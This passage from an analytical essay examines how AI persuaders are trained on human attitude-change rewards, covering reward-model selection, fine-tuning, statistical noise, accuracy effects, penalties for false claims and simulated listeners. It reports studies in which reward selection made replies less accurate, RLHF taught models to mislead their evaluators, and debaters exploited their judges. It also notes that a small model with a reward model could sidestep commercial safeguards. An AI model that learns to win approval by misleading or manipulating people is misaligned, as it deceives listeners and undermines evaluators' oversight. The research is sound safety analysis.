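where $s$ is 1 if the AI argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against it. Someone who drops from 70 to 60 after hearing the case against a policy therefore produces a reward of +10. Hackenburg and colleagues worded their statements so that the AI always argued for them, which makes $s$ always 1. They also averaged three ratings: how far the person supported the policy, whether they thought it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether they expected good consequences.

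Raw attitude change is a poor score because it depends heavily on where the listener starts. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested Llama models without any persuasion training, a listener's expected final rating was about 19.6 plus 0.79 times the starting rating. Someone who started at 20 would gain about 15 points, while someone who started at 90 would gain less than one. The limit of the scale and ordinary drift probably both contribute to this difference. Rewarding raw change would therefore partly reward the AI for being paired with people who disagreed with it. A fairer score would compare each final rating with the one expected for a similar person.

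The listener gives a final rating only when the conversation is over, but the AI has to choose a reply at every turn. In the second step, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, to predict the final change of opinion from the conversation so far. They cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) and used each as a separate training example. They also trained it to predict the listener's next message, whether the listener would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how the listener would rate the conversation. They added these predictions only to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the data.

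### Three ways to use it

The most direct way to use successful conversations is to fine-tune a model to imitate them. Hackenburg and colleagues first removed conversations held by models that were less persuasive than a written message from GPT-4o. They then predicted each listener's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue, and personal details such as age and politics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded the prediction by the most. They used 9,270 of the remaining 10,302 conversations for training and the rest for testing.

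Best-of-k selection, which Khan and colleagues called best-of-N, leaves the persuader unchanged and sends the listener whichever of $k$ candidate replies the reward model scores highest. Hackenburg and colleagues used 12 candidates in their second experiment and 20 in their third.

In reinforcement learning, the persuader writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and developers adjust the persuader so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Over many thousands of repetitions, the persuader can learn to write replies that it would almost never have produced before, including ones that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Best-of-k carries less of this risk because every candidate is something the persuader might have written anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues tested fine-tuning and best-of-k but not reinforcement learning, the strongest of the three methods.

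### What happened in the 19-model study

The table shows each model's persuasive effect in percentage points. Only the open models, both versions of Llama, received fine-tuning.

| Model | Experiment | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Second | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | Second | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
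| GPT-3.5 | Second | 8.4 | | 8.1 | |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Second | 8.6 | | 8.4 | |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.4 | | 11.5 | |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Third | 8.6 | | 8.9 | |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.1 | | 9.7 | |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.5 | | 11.8 | |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Third | 11.8 | | 12.7 | |

For the Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75), while fine-tuning added a non-significant 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69). The gain from the reward model was about the same with and without fine-tuning. For the companies' own models, the reward model made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63 points.

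A simple model of best-of-k helps to explain the smaller gains. Suppose the candidates' true effects vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with those effects. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the candidate with the highest prediction gains on average

$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_k, \qquad m_{12} \approx 1.63, \quad m_{20} \approx 1.87.$$

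Going from 12 candidates to 20 therefore adds only about 15% to the gain, so the number of candidates matters much less than how different they are. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the companies' models write more consistent replies, which would make $\sigma$ smaller. They also think their results underestimate the method, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. The reward model would have a wider range to choose from if one candidate told a story and another listed statistics.

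The small Llama improved the most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the reward model made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much larger and more expensive. They conclude that someone with limited computing power could build a highly persuasive AI and avoid the safeguards on companies' models. But the reward model was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which scored 12 of the small Llama's replies at every turn. Running the whole system on a laptop would also need a small model to score replies, and the study didn't test one.

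### What the training did to accuracy

Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.22 percentage points (interval 1.31 to 3.13). The reward model had no information about accuracy, and each set of 12 candidates came from the same persuader, so the fall suggests that the replies it predicted to be most persuasive were slightly less accurate than the ones it rejected. With the companies' models, accuracy fell by 1.20 points in the second experiment and 0.30 in the third, and both changes could easily be due to chance.

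The reward model also made the Llama models produce 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as further evidence that claim density drives persuasion. But they also estimated that each extra claim is associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for only 0.35 points of the reward model's 2.32-point persuasion gain. The reward model must have been selecting mainly for something else, perhaps more relevant claims or better answers to the listener's objections.

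Fine-tuning, by contrast, raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points (3.99 to 5.80). This is probably because most of the conversations Llama learned to imitate came from GPT-4o, which held all the conversations in the larger part of the first experiment. If so, Llama became more accurate by copying a more accurate model, and the persuasiveness of the conversations contributed little.

The two effects on accuracy are averages across the four versions of Llama. If they add up, the version with both kinds of training was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the one with neither. It was also 2.3 to 3.1 points more persuasive. Training for persuasion therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate overall, if another part of the training improves accuracy by more than the reward model reduces it.

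### How noisy the signal is

People's ratings change for many reasons besides the quality of the argument. They may click carelessly, remember something from the news, or already have doubts. Judging by the published standard errors, the residual standard deviation (the spread in final ratings after accounting for starting ones) was about 15 points in the 19-model study.

This makes small improvements expensive to detect. If two versions of an AI each talk to $n$ people, the difference between their average effects has a standard error of $SD\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference $\delta$ has to be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors, which gives

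$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times SD^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7 \times SD^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 15, detecting a difference of one point requires about 3,500 people per version. At the study's average of nine minutes per conversation, comparing two versions would take roughly 1,050 hours. Detecting a difference of five points would require about 140 people per version, and half a point would require about 14,000.

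Attitude change in a single conversation gives almost no signal about which argument is more persuasive. If one argument changes attitudes by one point more than another on average, and a trainer tries each on one person, the better argument will produce the larger change only about 52% of the time.

The noise may explain why fine-tuning didn't make Llama much more persuasive. Suppose conversations differ in their true persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3 points, on top of 15 points of noise. The top quarter would exceed their predictions by about 19 points on average, with less than one point coming from better persuasion and the rest from luck and unusually receptive listeners. A model that imitates these conversations therefore has little to learn from. The reward model learned from equally noisy conversations, but it had to predict the outcomes of all 56,283, which lets some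 of the luck average out.

Training doesn't require a significant result for every pair of replies, so noise makes it slower and more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Noise also makes large collections of conversations valuable to anyone who wants to build a persuasive AI. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that employs several of the researchers. They explain that the conversations often contain personal data and that someone could use transcripts marked with their persuasive effect to train persuasion models.

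A drawback of the policy is that outsiders can't recount the claims or recheck their accuracy, so they have to rely on the published scores. The policy also can't keep all such data private, since Salvi and colleagues' debates with GPT-4 are public, along with the participants' opinions before and after. But that dataset covers only hundreds of debates, compared with 18,978 conversations in the expert-persuader study, and the calculations above suggest that the difference in size matters.

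### Starting points, turns and time

Hackenburg and colleagues chose conversations for fine-tuning by comparing people's ratings with their expected ratings. This removes much of the unfairness of using raw change, but people who start near the top of the scale still have little room to move up. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve, a conversation had to beat its prediction by about 10 points to reach the top quarter. A conversation with someone who started at 90 could hardly ever do that, so the fine-tuned model probably saw few examples of how to talk to people who already agreed. In the first part of the study, the researchers reduced this problem by picking issues with moderate public support.

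A second difficulty is working out which messages changed the listener's opinion. A seven-turn conversation becomes seven training examples for the reward model, each a partial conversation labeled with the same final change. If the second message won the listener over and the fifth annoyed them, both appear in examples with the same label. With enough conversations, the reward model can learn which kinds of message tend to come before large changes, but it needs more data than it would if listeners reported their opinion at every turn.

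In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued against people's opinions on propositions from the GPT-4 debate trial, and the listeners rated their agreement after each message. A clustering program divided 84 of the listeners into two groups. The 44 people in the first group moved about 4 points on average. The 40 in the second moved about 44 points, with a large shift early on and a partial return later. For people like those in the second group, a reward based only on the final rating would credit the later messages with a change that the earlier ones had produced.

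The program divides people into as many groups as the researcher requests, so it would have produced two groups from almost any data. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the groups mostly reflect how much people's attitudes changed overall. They also warn that asking for a rating after every message can affect the answers. Ratings at each turn would still be a better guide to which messages worked than a single rating at the end.

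In the 19-model study, GPT-4o's conversations had lost almost all of their persuasive advantage over its written messages a month later. A reward based on the immediate ratings would therefore strongly favour conversation, while one based on the later ratings would barely distinguish the two.

### Why the reward cannot recognize a sound argument

Suppose an AI is arguing that the state pension age should rise, and has two possible replies. One gives the official forecast for the number of pensioners and explains what it means for the budget. The other gives an invented forecast that better suits the argument. If either reply would raise the listener's agreement from 40 to 48, both earn a reward of 8 and training reinforces them equally. If the invented forecast is slightly more dramatic and raises agreement to 49, training favours it.

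Collecting more data wouldn't distinguish the two replies, because ratings from a million listeners would only make the estimate of 8 points for each reply more precise. A more sophisticated formula wouldn't distinguish them either if it used only the ratings, which are the same for both. When researchers assign sides at random, the average reward equals persuasiveness as defined at the start, and truth advantage doesn't affect it.

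Selecting for persuasiveness can favor unsound arguments even when they are no more persuasive than sound ones, if they are easier to produce. For example, if an AI can think of one accurate forecast and nine invented ones, all equally persuasive on average, and sends the one with the highest score, it will send an invented one nine times out of ten. This example is hypothetical, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

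Researchers can see the problem directly on questions with a known answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions and write computer programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences, and found that it taught the models to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong.

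To find out whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training but rewarded the model only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to write better explanations, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked its answers as "unsure".

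Wen and colleagues conclude that the ordinary reward taught the model to exploit human weaknesses. The comparison supports this well because it changed the reward but kept the general method. It also shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming more convincing, so a developer who measured only approval would have seen little reason to prefer the more accurate model.

These experiments used models that are now old, but the problem seems to persist with better ones, since the debaters that Wells and colleagues trained in 2026 also learned to exploit their judge. The problem is worse for contested propositions, because nobody can build the perfect reward that Wen and colleagues used as a comparison.

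### Penalties for false claims

A developer could subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward $r$ for each false claim. For a conversation with $F$ false claims, the reward becomes $r - \lambda F$. The invented pension forecast would then score lower than the real one.

The 19-model study's estimate of 0.30 points per claim suggests roughly how large the penalty would have to be. If true and false claims are equally persuasive and the fact-checker never makes mistakes, a penalty above 0.30 would mean that inventing a claim lowers the reward. If the fact-checker instead catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, the penalty would need to be above 0.38 for false claims to lower the reward on average, and below 3 for true claims to still raise it. That range is wide, so even a fairly unreliable fact-checker could be useful.

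The harder problem is that the AI would learn what the fact-checker misses. It could switch to claims that nobody can verify, or choose true facts that mislead. GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to use only true claims, although they tested an instruction, not a training penalty. In the 19-model study, the researchers checked claims for accuracy but didn't use the results to choose replies.

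Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the AI. Those people could penalize false claims during training, although a campaign that benefits from such claims would have no reason to.

### Opponents and delayed ratings

Another option is to reward the change of opinion that remains after an opponent replies. In the pension example, an opponent who knows the official forecast could expose the invented one. The honest reply might then keep 7 of its 8 points and the dishonest one only 3. Unlike a fact-checker, an opponent can also point out what an argument leaves out.

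The best evidence for this idea comes from the reading test, but its judges wanted to find the right answer and could rely on verified quotations. A listener with an opinion about pensions may care more about how the policy would affect them than about which debater is right. Training both debaters on the same reward will also teach each to win over the listener in whatever way works, which may include attacking accurate claims. Belluzzo and colleagues came close to the required measurement in their debates, but didn't use raters' changes of opinion to train the debater.

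Waiting a few weeks before asking for the final rating would reward arguments that people still accept after they have had time to think, but it would be very expensive because it requires many more participants. If differences between persuaders fade as quickly as the effects in the 19-model study did, a one-point difference shrinks to about 0.4 points after a month, and detecting it takes about 22,000 people per version instead of 3,500. If they fade as quickly as the effects in the expert-persuader study did, detecting the remaining difference after 5 to 10 months would take more than 150,000 people per version, even if everyone returned for the second survey.

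It isn't clear that the delay would favour the truth either, because Costello and colleagues had to correct the false beliefs they created, so they couldn't measure how long those beliefs would have lasted. An invented statistic that nobody challenges might last as long as a real one. Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions after a delay, but only to see how long persuasion lasted.

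A developer could also reward attitude changes that match those in deliberative polls, but DeliberationBench advises against training models to do this. The reward would also work only for proposals that a poll has already covered.

### Simulated listeners

Human ratings are noisy and expensive, so developers may want to replace people with simulated ones. A language model can play someone with an opinion, process thousands of arguments and give a new rating after each. Most earlier simulations prompted an ordinary language model to act like a person.

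Moore and colleagues show why using attitude change as a training reward is risky. They had a simple persuader repeat one sentence at every turn, saying either that the proposition was true or that it was false. Ordinary simulated listeners moved about 8 to 10 points more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. One simulated listener's opinion on internet censorship moved by 89 points in response to repetition and by less than one point in response to GPT-5's arguments.

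The repeating persuader ranked first with one kind of simulated listener and second with another when Moore and colleagues compared it with five advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. An AI trained to persuade these listeners could learn to stop giving reasons.

Their alternative keeps an explicit record of the listener's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For the proposition that social media make people stupid, one linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim supports or undermines. The program then updates the probabilities, and a language model writes the listener's next reply. The repeating persuader came last of the six with this listener, as one would hope.

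It is less certain that the new listener behaves like a person. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations at 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the ordinary simulations, but another language model's rating is weak evidence about how people change their minds. A better test compared the simulations with 76 people who had similar starting beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the new listener and 0.145 for both others. The test covered only one proposition, and Moore and colleagues describe it as a pilot. On this evidence, the new listener is much less swayed by repetition but hardly better at predicting what a person will believe afterward.

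Moore and colleagues warn that training against an unrealistic simulation could systematically favour the wrong strategies, and that a realistic one could help someone build a more manipulative AI. They leave it to future work to test whether persuaders trained on simulations can also persuade people.

A perfect simulation of human listeners would make training cheaper, but it would also reproduce their mistakes. The Bayesian listener's calculation uses how relevant a claim is, which side it supports and how it is expressed, but not whether it is true, so the invented pension forecast would get the same reward as the real one.
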